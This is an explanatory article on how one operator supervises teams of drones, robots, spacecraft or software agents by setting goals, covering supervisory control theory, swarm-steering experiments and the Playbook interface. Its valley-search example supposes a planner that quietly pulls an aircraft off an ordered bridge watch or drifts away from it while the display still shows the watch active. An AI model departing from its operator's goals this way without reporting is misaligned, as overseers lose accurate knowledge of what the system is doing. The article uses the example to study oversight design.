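# How human operators supervise groups of autonomous systems by setting goals

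## What does it mean to supervise autonomous systems through goals?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, watches what happens and intervenes when necessary, while automation carries out the work. People run power stations, aircraft and factory robots this way. The operator is the person outside the automated system who has authority to set its goals. One operator can also direct a group of drones, robots, spacecraft or software agents by stating what the group should achieve. Software then works out which member does what, and when. An instruction addressed to the group rather than to one of its members is called a system-level command.

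Much of the research on groups began with a shortage of people. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) explained that the armed forces wanted one operator to supervise several vehicles while handling an already heavy load of other tasks. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, reported that the US Department of Defense expected operators to shift from watching vehicles and sensors to watching the goals, tasks and status of whole missions, with one person using automation to do the work of two or three. Their interviews with 27 specialists gave little reason to think that existing displays would support this change, since the displays were already inadequate for the work operators were doing.

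### Sheridan's definition

The concept owes most to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied machines that people operate from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, particularly semiautonomous systems under human supervision. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came out of a US National Research Council workshop, defined supervisory control more fully, in both a strict and a broad sense.

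Supervision in the strict sense means that one or more operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (motors, rudders and other parts that act on the world) and the task environment. Closing a loop means measuring the effect of one action and using it to correct the next, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn a short command into detailed actions, or a mass of data into a summary display, even without immediate feedback. The operator may be unable to tell the two apart, because everything the operator sees and does passes through the computer in both cases.

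The name comes from an analogy with a person who supervises staff by giving them general directives, which they turn into detailed work and report back on in summary. The machinery being supervised can be very simple. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the automatic doors.

Under manual control, the person closes the control loop, as when a pilot looks at the horizon, moves the stick and looks again. On the ten-level scale that Chen and colleagues reproduce, manual control is level 1, where the computer offers no assistance, and full autonomy is level 10, where the computer makes every decision and ignores the operator. Supervisory control covers the levels in between, which differ in how much authority the automation has.

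Sheridan and Hennessy also describe supervision as a cycle of five steps. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors its work while making small adjustments, intervenes when the automation cannot handle a situation, and learns from the result to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals. Interventions return the operator to instructing at longer intervals, and lessons take longer still to reach the planning step. From this they conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, since the human supervisor must keep the ability to set subgoals. Designers therefore need to preserve that ability.

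Chen and colleagues point out that how much the operator has to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the earlier planning and instruction. The form of the instruction therefore matters a good deal.

### Actions, plans, goals and constraints

Suppose that one operator has four small aircraft and is looking for a missing walker in a valley. The only way out on foot is a bridge at the lower end, so the operator also wants one aircraft kept over it. At 14:00 the operator types three lines:

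> Search the whole valley by 15:00.
> Keep one aircraft over the bridge until the search ends.
> Never fly north of the ridge.

The first two lines are goals and the last is a constraint. The operator could have given the aircraft more detailed instructions, which would have divided the work differently.

| What the operator gives | Example in the valley | What the automation must do | What it may choose |
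|---|---|---|---|
| An action | "Aircraft 2, fly to the bridge." | Carry out the action, or report that it cannot | Little beyond steering |
| A plan | "Aircraft 2, circle the bridge until 14:30, then let aircraft 3 take over." | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | Details within each step |
| A goal | "Keep one aircraft over the bridge." | Bring about or maintain that state, or report that it cannot | Which aircraft, by what route, when to swap |
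| A constraint | "Never fly north of the ridge." | Stay within the limit, or report that it cannot | Anything within the limit |

The duties in the table follow *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on the control of unmanned military vehicles. In it, Christopher Miller, a researcher at the firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, defines a goal as a desired partial state of the world. It is partial because the operator fixes one feature of the future and leaves the planner free to decide the rest. A system given a plan instead of a goal has less freedom and less responsibility for results. An aircraft that flies its assigned route has done what its plan requires, even if the walker was never near that route.

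Miller also allows stipulations, which are actions or states that any plan must include, and statements of priority. For a constraint, Miller asks the automation to avoid the forbidden state if possible and to report if it can't. A hard constraint is stricter because no plan may break it. If the whole valley can only be covered by crossing the ridge, software with a hard constraint against crossing it must leave part of the valley unsearched or return no plan.

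Whether something is a goal or part of a plan depends on the level at which one looks. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, compares the request "Get me to LAX on Monday" with a longer one that names the booking site and asks for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The short request delegates more decisions. The paper also breaks a task called "Overfly target" into getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target and taking the picture, and then breaks the flight into a series of waypoints. Flying to the target is one step of the larger task, but it works much like a goal for any software that picks the waypoints. Sheridan and Hennessy had made a similar point about control hierarchies, in which the reasons for a decision lie one level up and the resources for carrying it out lie one level down.

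Some interfaces that appear to accept goals actually accept high-level plans. Miller's early prototypes let an operator order an "Airfield Denial" mission, which is a type of task, but not request the state in which a given airfield no longer exists. Miller thought that allowing such a request would require changing how the system represented tasks. The software fills in a known pattern of work when given a task, but if it were given a state, it could in principle find another way to reach it, including one the operator had not thought of.

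### A ladder from commands to goals

Spaceflight has a shorter version of the same progression. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) divides the execution of routine missions by uncrewed spacecraft into four levels of autonomy.

At level E1, controllers on the ground run the mission in real time, and the spacecraft stores commands only for safety. At E2, the ground prepares the operations in advance and an on-board scheduler releases the commands. At E3, the spacecraft also adapts, responding to events and running stored control procedures. At E4, it executes goal-oriented operations and replans the mission on board. The ground therefore sends actions at E1, a plan at E2, a plan with prepared responses at E3 and goals at E4.

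Much of the interest in the upper levels comes from the distances involved in space missions. ECSS notes that a deep-space mission typically has to continue normal operations without ground contact for ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, the period when the Sun lies between the spacecraft and the Earth. Controllers cannot approve each step during that time.

Ground controllers keep their authority over a spacecraft even as it becomes more autonomous. They must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. In normal modes, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again, even through a routine change of mode. The spacecraft must also report every autonomous action of operational significance. The standard is much less detailed on E4 than on the levels below. It refers to detailed requirements for on-board schedules, stored procedures and responses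 to events, but to none for goal-oriented replanning.

### Planners, orchestrators and replanning

The planner is the software that turns goals into plans. In Miller's design, it checks whether the operator's instructions are feasible and expands incomplete instructions into a plan that vehicles can execute. If the operator picks targets beyond the vehicles' fuel range, the planner must report this instead of producing a plan. A separate component makes momentary adjustments during the flight.

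When there are several agents, a person or program must also divide the work. An orchestrator is the component that splits a goal among agents and coordinates them. It may be part of the planner or a separate program. In the valley example, suppose the software divides the search area into twelve strips, each of which takes one aircraft fifteen minutes to search. It sends aircraft 2 to the bridge and assigns four strips to each of the other three aircraft. If we ignore flying time between strips, the search ends at exactly 15:00.

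Teams of language-model agents now have the same structure. A person states a goal in ordinary words, an orchestrator divides it into subtasks, and other agents carry these out with software tools. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes agents that interpret goals, select actions and work under delegated authority, and it compares designing their environment to management. This comparison is similar to Sheridan's analogy with a supervisor and staff, but it applies to software agents rather than vehicles.

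Replanning means changing the plan during execution because the situation, the resources or the goals have changed. In the valley, the planner can make some changes without asking the operator, because they leave the three typed lines intact. If wind slows one aircraft, the planner can give a strip to another. It can also alter routes, search the strips in a different order, or let aircraft 3 relieve aircraft 2 at the bridge. Dropping the bridge watch, moving the deadline or crossing the ridge would change what the operator asked for, so these changes need the operator's decision. The typed lines do not specify which changes need a decision, so somebody has to build that distinction into the system or enter it along with the goals.

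### In the loop and on the loop

A human operator is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until the operator commands or approves the action, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the operator watches and can override it. Suppose the planner selects aircraft 3 to relieve aircraft 2. An operator in the loop must approve the move before aircraft 3 sets off. If the operator is on the loop, aircraft 3 sets off without approval, but the operator can call it back.

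The phrases "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are common in the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch used "on the loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and "out of the loop" for robots that do so without any human input. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) matched the on-the-loop category to what a US military directive calls a "human-supervised" autonomous weapon system (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2013). Human Rights Watch still counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human made no practical difference.

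Usage outside the military is looser. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to trustworthy AI, describes "in the loop" as a capability for human intervention in every decision, which is a weaker requirement than making the system wait for approval. It is safer to ask whether an operator is in the loop for a particular decision than for a whole system. Miller lets an operator require approval for one subtask and give the automation full authority over the next, so the valley operator could be on the loop for swaps at the bridge and in the loop for any proposal to abandon it.

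### The trouble with freedom to replan

At 14:30, six of the twelve strips are done, and one of the three searching aircraft fails. The two aircraft still searching would finish the remaining strips at 15:15. If the aircraft at the bridge joined them, the three could finish by 15:00. The planner could also meet the deadline and keep the bridge watch, but leave two strips unsearched.

Each of these plans fails to meet part of what the operator typed. Under Miller's rules, the software should report that it can no longer achieve all the goals. But a planner that ranks plans by the area searched before the deadline will take the aircraft off the bridge, even when it is working correctly. The operator knows the walker may leave by the bridge, but the planner has only a line of text and perhaps a number for its importance.

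One remedy is to forbid replanning, but the operator would then have to reassign three aircraft by hand in the middle of a search, which is the work that goal-setting was supposed to remove. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that losing control through inappropriate action becomes more likely as the distance between levels of control grows, unless subordinates exercise local control by interpreting global commands. The valley example suggests that local interpretation can also cause a loss of control, because it keeps the search going after an aircraft fails but can leave the bridge unwatched.

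The change may also be gradual, and an operator who cannot follow every event may miss it. Suppose the planner widens aircraft 2's circle around the bridge to cover a neighbouring strip, then widens it again after another delay, until the bridge is out of the camera's view for most of each lap. The display may still list the bridge watch as active, because nobody cancelled it and the typed line didn't specify how close an aircraft must stay to count as over the bridge.

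## How can one command move a whole group from one state to another?

At the end of the valley example, the display still listed a bridge watch that the aircraft had mostly given up. An operator needs a definition of the group's state to tell whether a command has worked. Control theorists have two that suit groups of robots. In the first, the group is in one of a few modes, such as searching or returning, and a command allows or causes a jump between them. The second applies to swarms, large groups of simple robots that react mainly to their neighbours. A swarm's state is the pattern it settles into, and a command may or may not push it into another pattern.

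### Allowing and forbidding events

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes systems whose state changes abruptly when an event occurs. A factory machine, for instance, is idle, working or broken down, and events such as "start" and "breakdown" move it from one state to another. The basic model includes the order of events but not their timing.

The theory separates the plant, which is the thing to be controlled, from the supervisor, which is a program or set of rules rather than a person. After each event, the supervisor determines which events may happen next. It can disable some events, which Ramadge and Wonham call controllable, but it can never disable uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or a lost message. The plant then produces one of the enabled events by itself.

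We can treat the four aircraft in the valley as a single plant with four states: standby, search, track and return. "Track" means following a person a camera has detected. The team starts on standby.

| Event | Change of state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| launch | standby → search | Yes |
| permit | search → search | No, because the operator presses the button |
| track | search → track | Depends on how the aircraft are built |
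| lose | track → search | No |
| recall | search or track → return | Yes |
| low fuel | search or track → return | No |
| land | return → standby | No |

The operator's rule might be "never track without permission". More exactly, the team may enter "track" only if the operator has pressed "permit" since the team last entered "search" from another state.

Let L be the set of all event sequences that the team could physically produce, and K the set of those that obey the rule. Both sets include the beginnings of all their sequences, so a sequence cannot break the rule and later become acceptable. Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

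KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If a sequence obeys the rule, it must still obey the rule after any uncontrollable event that could happen next is added. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can hold the plant to exactly the sequences in K if and only if K meets this condition.

If "track" is controllable, the rule passes the test, because only an entry into "track" can break it and the supervisor can disable that event. The supervisor needs one bit of memory. "Permit" turns the bit on, and every new entry into "search" turns it off. The supervisor enables "track" only while the bit is on, and it never disables any other event.

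If "track" is uncontrollable, the rule fails after a single event. The sequence "launch" is in K, and "launch, track" is in L because a camera may detect somebody at once, but "launch, track" isn't in K because nobody has given permission. Ramadge and Wonham show that every rule has a largest controllable part, which is the least restrictive behaviour that a supervisor can guarantee within the rule. In this example it contains only the empty sequence, because the supervisor can prevent unauthorised tracking only by disabling "launch". The aircraft therefore never leave standby.

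Whether "track" is controllable depends on the aircraft, not on what the operator types. It is uncontrollable if the onboard software starts following a person as soon as the camera detects one. A designer could split the event into an uncontrollable "sighting", which leaves the team in "search", and a later, controllable "track". The rule can then be enforced without anyone controlling what the cameras see.

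### Ordering a change

A supervisor that enables "track" only allows the team to start tracking. The aircraft may keep searching, and under the basic theory, the supervisor cannot make them switch. Similarly, if the operator withdraws permission while the team is tracking, the supervisor can block the next entry into "track" but cannot end the current one.

The problem appears in the model if we add an event called "order", which the operator can trigger during a search and which also counts as permission. Under a new rule, "track" must be the next event after "order". This rule isn't controllable, even if "track" is, because the supervisor cannot disable "low fuel", which could occur first.

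Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, give the supervisor a second power, which is to make a forcible event happen, preempting all other events, including uncontrollable ones. An event may be forcible without being controllable. Their example is the landing of a plane, which a controller can bring about within, say, fifteen minutes but cannot prevent forever.

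They then replace the controllability condition with a weaker one. After every acceptable sequence, either no uncontrollable event can break the rule, or the rule must allow at least one forcible event and no other events. The order to track now meets the condition if "track" is forcible. After "launch, order", the supervisor forces "track" before "low fuel" can occur.

That result assumes that a forced event always happens before any competing event. If a radio message takes two seconds to arrive, an aircraft may turn for home before receiving it. The designer may also want a low-fuel return to take priority, since an order that overrides it could result in the loss of the aircraft.

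Forcing events can make a supervisor less restrictive as well as more powerful. Reniers and Cai give the example of a small factory in which one machine feeds another through a buffer with a single space. A supervisor that can only disable events must sometimes stop the first machine from starting because trouble might follow. If the supervisor can also force the second machine to start or be repaired, it can let the first machine run and respond if trouble arises.

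But forcing does not help the team whose supervisor cannot prevent "track". Even if the supervisor can force "recall", it must do so immediately after "launch", before an unauthorised "track" can occur. The team therefore heads home before the operator could give permission.

The supervisor may also not see every event. If an aircraft loses sight of a walker and does not report it, "still tracking" and "searching again" look the same from the ground, so the supervisor has to send the same order in both cases. An order needed in one situation may then cut off harmless behaviour in another that looks identical. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, study supervisors that can force events but not disable them. They prove that when such supervisors cannot see every event, there is generally no single least restrictive one, so a designer may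 have to choose which harmless behaviour to give up.

### From one plant to several agents

Treating the team as one plant hides the fact that four aircraft have to change state. If each aircraft has four states, the team has 4⁴ = 256 joint states, and a team of ten has more than a million. Ramadge and Wonham acknowledge this exponential growth and suggest building supervisors from smaller modules. If the modules have conflicting objectives, though, together they can prevent the plant from finishing its work.

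When the aircraft act independently, the model changes the state of one aircraft at a time, so moving all four from "search" to "track" takes four events, with fourteen possible mixed states in between. A system-level command is closer to a shared event, in which all four change together. Real messages may reach some aircraft before others, and an operator whose display shows one mode for the whole team would not see this.

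Ramadge and Wonham's best-known example shows how a supervisor can enforce a rule about a group by controlling its individual members. A cat and a mouse, which could stand for autonomous vehicles in a factory, move through one-way doors between five rooms. The supervisor can close any door except one. It must keep the animals from being in the same room and ensure that both can always return to where they started, while giving them as much freedom as possible. The animals have 25 joint states, but the supervisor needs only two states. When either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in.

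This framework only partly fits agents that hold explicit goals. A designer can mark certain states as completed tasks and require that the plant can always reach one of them, but this doesn't guarantee that the agents will try to complete the tasks. Ramadge and Wonham also take the set of acceptable sequences as given and don't address how to specify it. And a planner can make important decisions without causing any event in the model. The aircraft that widened its circle around the bridge stayed in "search", so a supervisor with these four states would have had no event to disable.

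### Flocks and rings

A swarm's patterns of movement come from the rules by which each robot steers, not from a list of modes given to the robots. *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with two such patterns. In a flock, all agents head the same way and the group travels. In a torus, they circle a nearly fixed centre in the same direction, which could suit watching a perimeter or waiting over a place.

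Agent i has a position cᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a heading θᵢ, and it moves at a constant speed s:

dxᵢ/dt = s cos θᵢ  dyᵢ/dt = s sin θᵢ  dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

An agent can turn but cannot stop, like a fixed-wing aircraft. At any moment it sees another agent at distance d with probability 1/d, or with certainty if d is below 1. Three terms determine the direction it steers toward. In the formulas, vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 along the agent's heading, and each sum runs over the visible neighbours j given in the third column.

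| Term | Formula | Neighbours that count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | rᵢ = −Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ) / ‖cⱼ − cᵢ‖² | Within a short radius Rᵣ | Turn away from agents that are too close |
| Orientation | oᵢ = (vᵢ + Σ vⱼ) / ‖vᵢ + Σ vⱼ‖ | Within a larger radius Rₒ | Line up with nearby agents |
| Attraction | aᵢ = Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ) / ‖Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ)‖ | All visible agents | Turn towards the group |

The agent adds the three terms to get uᵢ = rᵢ + oᵢ + aᵢ and turns towards the result at a rate of ωᵢ = k(angle of uᵢ − θᵢ), where k sets how sharply the agent turns. Orientation and attraction always have length 1. Repulsion from a single neighbour has length 1/d, so at a distance of 0.2 it is five times as strong as either of the others and largely determines the direction of uᵢ.

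Both patterns are attractors, which means that the group settles into them from many starting positions and goes back to them after a small disturbance. The flock comes from the orientation term. If the other two terms are absent, each agent's turning rate is approximately

dθᵢ/dt = k/(nᵢ + 1) × Σ (θⱼ − θᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of its neighbours. Every agent turns towards the average heading around it, and the headings converge if a chain of neighbours links the whole group.

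The torus depends more on attraction. An agent that cannot stop will overshoot the centre of the group and turn back, so it ends up circling. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014) reduced the orientation radius to zero, and the agents still circled, though some went clockwise and others anticlockwise. Orientation makes them all circle the same way. Agents close together on a ring have almost the same heading, so lining up with near neighbours can support a torus as well as a flock.

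In their 2014 experiments, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich showed that a torus and a flock can both form under the same rules. They ran 100 simulations for each orientation radius, starting the agents at random positions and headings. With a radius of about 8, a swarm of 100 agents was roughly as likely to form a torus as a flock, and the outcome depended only on the starting conditions and chance.

### Pushing a swarm from one pattern to the other

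An operator can turn a torus into a flock by broadcasting a larger orientation radius to every agent, but broadcasting the old value would not bring the torus back. When the radius shrank again, the flock remained a flock until the radius reached zero, where it broke up into the disordered circling described above. The pattern depended on the swarm's history as well as the current radius, a property known as hysteresis.

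Brown, Kerman and Goodrich therefore left the rules unchanged and influenced only some of the agents, which they call stakeholders. The operator places a waypoint, and each stakeholder mixes the direction to it, q̂ᵢ, with one of its usual terms. When the operator leads by attraction, the stakeholder replaces aᵢ with

ρq̂ᵢ + (1 − ρ)aᵢ, rescaled to length 1

Leading by orientation does the same to oᵢ. The priority ρ runs from 0, where the stakeholder ignores the operator, to 1, where the waypoint completely replaces the term. The other agents receive no command and react only to what they see their neighbours do.

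These tests used a simulated operator with a constant waypoint instead of a person. The swarm had 25 seconds to settle, 200 seconds under influence, and 50 seconds without it to test whether the new pattern would last. The number of stakeholders ranged from 10 to 100 and the priority from 0.1 to 1, with ten trials for each combination.

Attraction was better for turning a flock into a torus if there were enough stakeholders and the priority was high enough. Too much influence could also prevent this change. With many stakeholders at a priority of 1, the agents bunched together and circled the waypoint as a compact flock, then flew off as a flock when the influence ended. Orientation was better for turning a torus into a flock. Leading by attraction pulled the stakeholders ahead of the others and stretched the group, which usually fell back into a torus afterwards.

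The operator would therefore need to know which kind of influence suits which change. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich propose an interface in which the operator asks for the other pattern and software applies the right kind of influence. The change would then take a single system-level command, although the software would still have to keep applying the influence for some time.

The number of stakeholders needed for a reliable switch rose quickly with the size of the swarm, but it stayed roughly constant in swarms of 100 to 400 agents when ordinary agents gave special weight to any stakeholders they could see. But if a few agents can switch the whole swarm for the operator, a few faulty or hijacked agents can too. Requiring an ordinary agent to see more stakeholders before it gives them that weight reduces the danger, although it also makes the swarm less responsive.

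### Span and persistence

Brown and Goodrich's group describes an operator's influence by its span, the number of agents it reaches, and its persistence, how long it lasts. They argue that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. An operator can turn the group quickly by reaching every agent, but must exert influence for longer when reaching only a few, and may never succeed.

In *Balancing Human and Inter-Agent Influences for Shared Control of Bio-Inspired Collectives*, Brown, Jung and Goodrich (2014) study a swarm of 100 agents. With 40 stakeholders at a priority of 0.7, the swarm changed from a flock to a torus. Thirty stakeholders at a priority of 0.3 could not overcome the other agents' influence. Twenty at a priority of 1 followed the waypoint so closely that they lost contact with the rest.

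These cases are better evidence about the strength of influence than about its duration, since the operator's influence lasted 200 seconds in every trial. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues treat priority as an indirect measure of persistence, which is debatable, and they call their early attempts at a formal theory inconclusive. They measured steering more directly. Eight people turned flocks at an average of 2.96 degrees per second with 40 stakeholders and 4.94 with 70.

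The trade-off also applies to watching a swarm. To estimate a flock's heading to within five degrees, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues needed 0.2 seconds of data from 20 visible agents, or 7.2 seconds from two.

They then asked people to manage four flocks at once. Each flock had a target heading that drifted at random, and the participant steered it by moving a waypoint. Only one flock was visible at a time. The analysis covers 33 participants, who each did all four versions of the task. A flock counted as under control if it was within five degrees of its target at least half the time.

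| Agents influenced and visible, per flock | Drift of the target | Flocks under control, predicted | Flocks under control, measured | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 20 | Slow | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| 70 and 20 | Fast | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| 40 and 2 | Slow | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| 40 and 2 | Fast | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

The participants managed fewer flocks than predicted in every version, though the versions ranked roughly as expected. In the two middle versions, participants controlled about the same number of flocks, but they reported a higher workload in the one where they could influence and see fewer agents, even though its targets drifted more slowly. Working with a small span thus took extra effort that was not reflected in the number of flocks. The study cannot show whether influence or visibility mattered more, because the experimenters changed both together.

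The results support treating a flock as one unit. Participants could leave one flock to attend to another, and the first would still be a flock when they returned, although it might be off course. This is relevant to fan-out, the number of groups one operator can supervise effectively.

### When it pays to wait

Most automated systems do worse the longer the operator ignores them. Sycara (2016), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that robot swarms can be an exception, because delaying a command sometimes improves the result. This effect is called neglect benevolence, a concept Walker and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, a study of swarms that operators control over a delayed connection.

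In the flock-and-torus simulations, for example, when the simulated operator led a flock by orientation to form a torus, the stakeholders often circled the waypoint in opposite directions, which kept the ring from forming. The ring appeared after the operator stopped. Another command in the meantime would have prolonged the disorder, but an operator watching the screen might well have sent one because the first seemed to have failed.

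Timing can matter even without such confusion. Suppose a line of robots starts bunched together and is spreading out to gaps of 100 metres. The difference between the actual gap and the target shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, with a time constant of 10 seconds. The operator now wants gaps of 60 metres.

- If the operator sends the new command at once, the gaps come within a metre of 60 after about 41 seconds.
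- If the operator waits 9 seconds, the gaps are passing 60 metres anyway, and the new command holds them there.
- If the operator waits until the robots have settled to within a metre of the old target, the whole process takes about 83 seconds.

The best moment in this example falls between the earliest and the latest, and it would be hard to find by eye in a swarm with many robots moving in two dimensions. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the effect formally, proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for the best time to send a command. It also suggests that software could advise the operator. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants who had to change the shape of a swarm learned with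 practice to approximate the best timing. Displays showing the quantities on which the robots were converging could help them do better.

If an interface confirms only that the robots have received a command, the operator cannot tell whether the swarm is still changing or has settled into the wrong pattern. This complicates the usual advice to intervene early.

### Parameters, leaders, selections and beacons

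Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, sort the ways of influencing a swarm into four types.

| Method | What the operator does | Which robots react | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a parameter | Changes a number in the robots' rules | Usually all of them | Until the next change |
| Steering a leader | Controls one or more members continuously | Those near the leader | As long as the operator steers |
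| Selecting robots | Picks a group and gives it a behaviour | The chosen robots, wherever they go | Until the next instruction |
| Placing a beacon | Attaches a behaviour to a place | Any robot that comes within range | Until the operator removes the beacon |

Parameter setting has the drawback of hysteresis, at least in the flock-and-torus model. Leaders work well with flocks. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues describe an earlier user study by Pendleton and Goodrich in which participants guided foraging flocks equally well with a leader or with stakeholders, but did worse and found the work harder with a "predator" that drove agents away. A leader could not steer a torus, however, because it attracted more and more followers until the ring became a flock behind it.

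Kolling and colleagues compared selections with beacons. Thirty-two participants controlled simulated robots that had to find information sources, collect their data and stay in radio contact with a base. Each participant used only one method, but both methods offered the same seven behaviours, including stopping, moving to a point, spreading out and wandering at random. Participants carried out five-minute missions on five maps, which ranged from open ground to cluttered rooms.

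With 100 robots, participants scored an average of 779 points using selections and 627 using beacons. They gave 56 instructions per mission using selections, each affecting about 10 robots, and 39 using beacons, each affecting about 30. Beacons therefore changed robots' behaviour more often, 1,027 times per mission against 428, and participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. A beacon may affect robots that just happen to pass through its range, which could partly explain this.

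The advantage of selections over beacons grew with the size of the swarm. On the two maps where Kolling and colleagues varied the number of robots, their fitted lines gave about 693 points for selections and 686 for beacons with 50 robots, and about 571 and 466 with 200. Robots in the larger swarms had weaker sensors to keep the swarms about equally capable overall, and autonomous programs did about as well with 200 robots as with 50. The drop in both scores therefore probably came from the difficulty of instructing so many robots.

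On open ground, robots that wandered at random collected 64 percent of the available information, while participants collected 49 percent with selections and 38 percent with beacons. The random program was equivalent to an operator who did nothing after the start. On maps with obstacles, scores fell sharply for the simple programs and less for participants, which Kolling and colleagues take as a sign that people adapt better to complex surroundings. But participants did not differ significantly from the random program on the three most complex maps, so their smaller fall partly reflects a lower starting point.

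The best programs did better than the participants on every map. They had an advantage because their designers knew the task and had built in a rule for approaching information sources, while the participants had to produce that behaviour by hand from simpler ones. Setting a goal such as "collect as much as you can" would have been much less work for the participants, but the swarm could not accept such a goal.

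### When the agents have goals of their own

The agents in the flock-and-torus model have no memory and react only to their neighbours and the operator's current input. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to robots with a goal beyond the shape of the group. They may not, because a stakeholder can turn its neighbours only if they line up with it automatically. For an aircraft ordered to search a particular strip, following a neighbour could conflict with those orders, and an influence strong enough to turn it might interrupt the search.

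A stable pattern can nevertheless resemble a goal that the group maintains. Agents circling over the bridge in a torus would keep circling while the operator attended to something else, and they would recover from small disturbances. But if fog hid the bridge from every camera, they would still keep circling, and none of them could report that the watch had failed, because the rules that keep them in a ring don't refer to the bridge.

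## What goals can an operator enter with maps, menus and priority settings?

The goal-entry interface is the display and controls an operator uses to state, change and cancel goals. In its structured forms, the operator clicks on a map, picks from a menu or fills in a field, for example to identify the bridge to be watched. This leaves little doubt about what the operator selected, but the planner still has to determine anything the form has no field for.

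### What each kind of entry leaves open

| What the operator enters | Example in the valley | What the planner decides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An area drawn on a map | The outline of the valley | How to divide the area and in what order to search it | How thoroughly to search |
| A task and a target | "Watch" and the bridge | Which aircraft, by what route, at what height | How close the aircraft must stay |
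| A play, or named template for group behaviour | "Area search" | Which of the permitted variations to use | What to do if none of them suits the situation |
| A number of vehicles | One for the bridge, three for the search | Which ones, and when they swap | Whether a swap may leave a short gap |
| A priority | Search ranks above watch | Which goal gives way in a conflict | How much of the lower goal to give up |
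| A limit | No flight north of the ridge | Anything within the limit | Whether the limit holds in an emergency |
| A deadline | Search finished by 15:00 | Speed and order of work | Whether a late search is better than an incomplete one |

The effect of the priorities an operator enters depends on how the software combines them. Miller describes a system in which commanders decided in advance which messages mattered most on a crowded battlefield network. One rule might give any request for weather information a value of 0.2. Another might give 0.8 to weather information that a reconnaissance task requests from a particular satellite for a particular division. A request of the second kind matches both rules, and the software uses whichever comes first in the list. If the general rule comes first, the more specific request gets only 0.2.

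Several levels of command can also set values for the same request. In Miller's example, a commander's rules give a request a value of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5 and has chosen to overrule subordinates, so the value becomes 0.5. The commander above that gives it 0.7 and has chosen to average, so the final value is 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7.

The system could also award part of a request's value when the request is only partly met. That makes sense for a weather report that arrives a little late. But an operator might consider a bridge watch with long gaps worthless, and the system would still count it as a partial success.

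### The Playbook

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a more complete form of structured entry. At the time, each unmanned aircraft in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, while a programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, aimed to have one person control five or more aircraft. The researchers modelled their design on American football, in which the quarterback calls a play by name. The call can be short because every player knows the play and can adapt it to what the other team does.

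In the Playbook, a hierarchy of tasks takes the place of the players' training. The operator and the planner both use it. Part of an example for combat aircraft looks like this:

- **Perform mission:** combat air patrol, air attack or ground attack
- **Ground attack:** fly in, attack the target and fly out, with the option of suppressing air defences
- **Fly in:** take off, assemble if required, then fly to the objective
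- **Suppress air defences:** use artillery, a decoy or an additional attack

The hierarchy records which subtasks are required, which are alternatives and which must come first. Each task also has blanks to fill in, such as a location or a start time. An operator calls a play by choosing among the alternatives and filling in some of the blanks.

The first prototype offered three plays, including "Airfield Denial". An operator who chose it had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map. Each click filled a specific blank in the play, so the software could treat one click as a target and the next as a base. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner. Miller and colleagues report that as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for the team.

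An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, could go further down the hierarchy. Under "fly in", for example, the operator could choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, set altitude limits, add waypoints or pick particular aircraft. A pilot in the air would more likely give a short order, such as "Reconnoiter" and an area, which is faster but leaves the path and speed to the unmanned aircraft.

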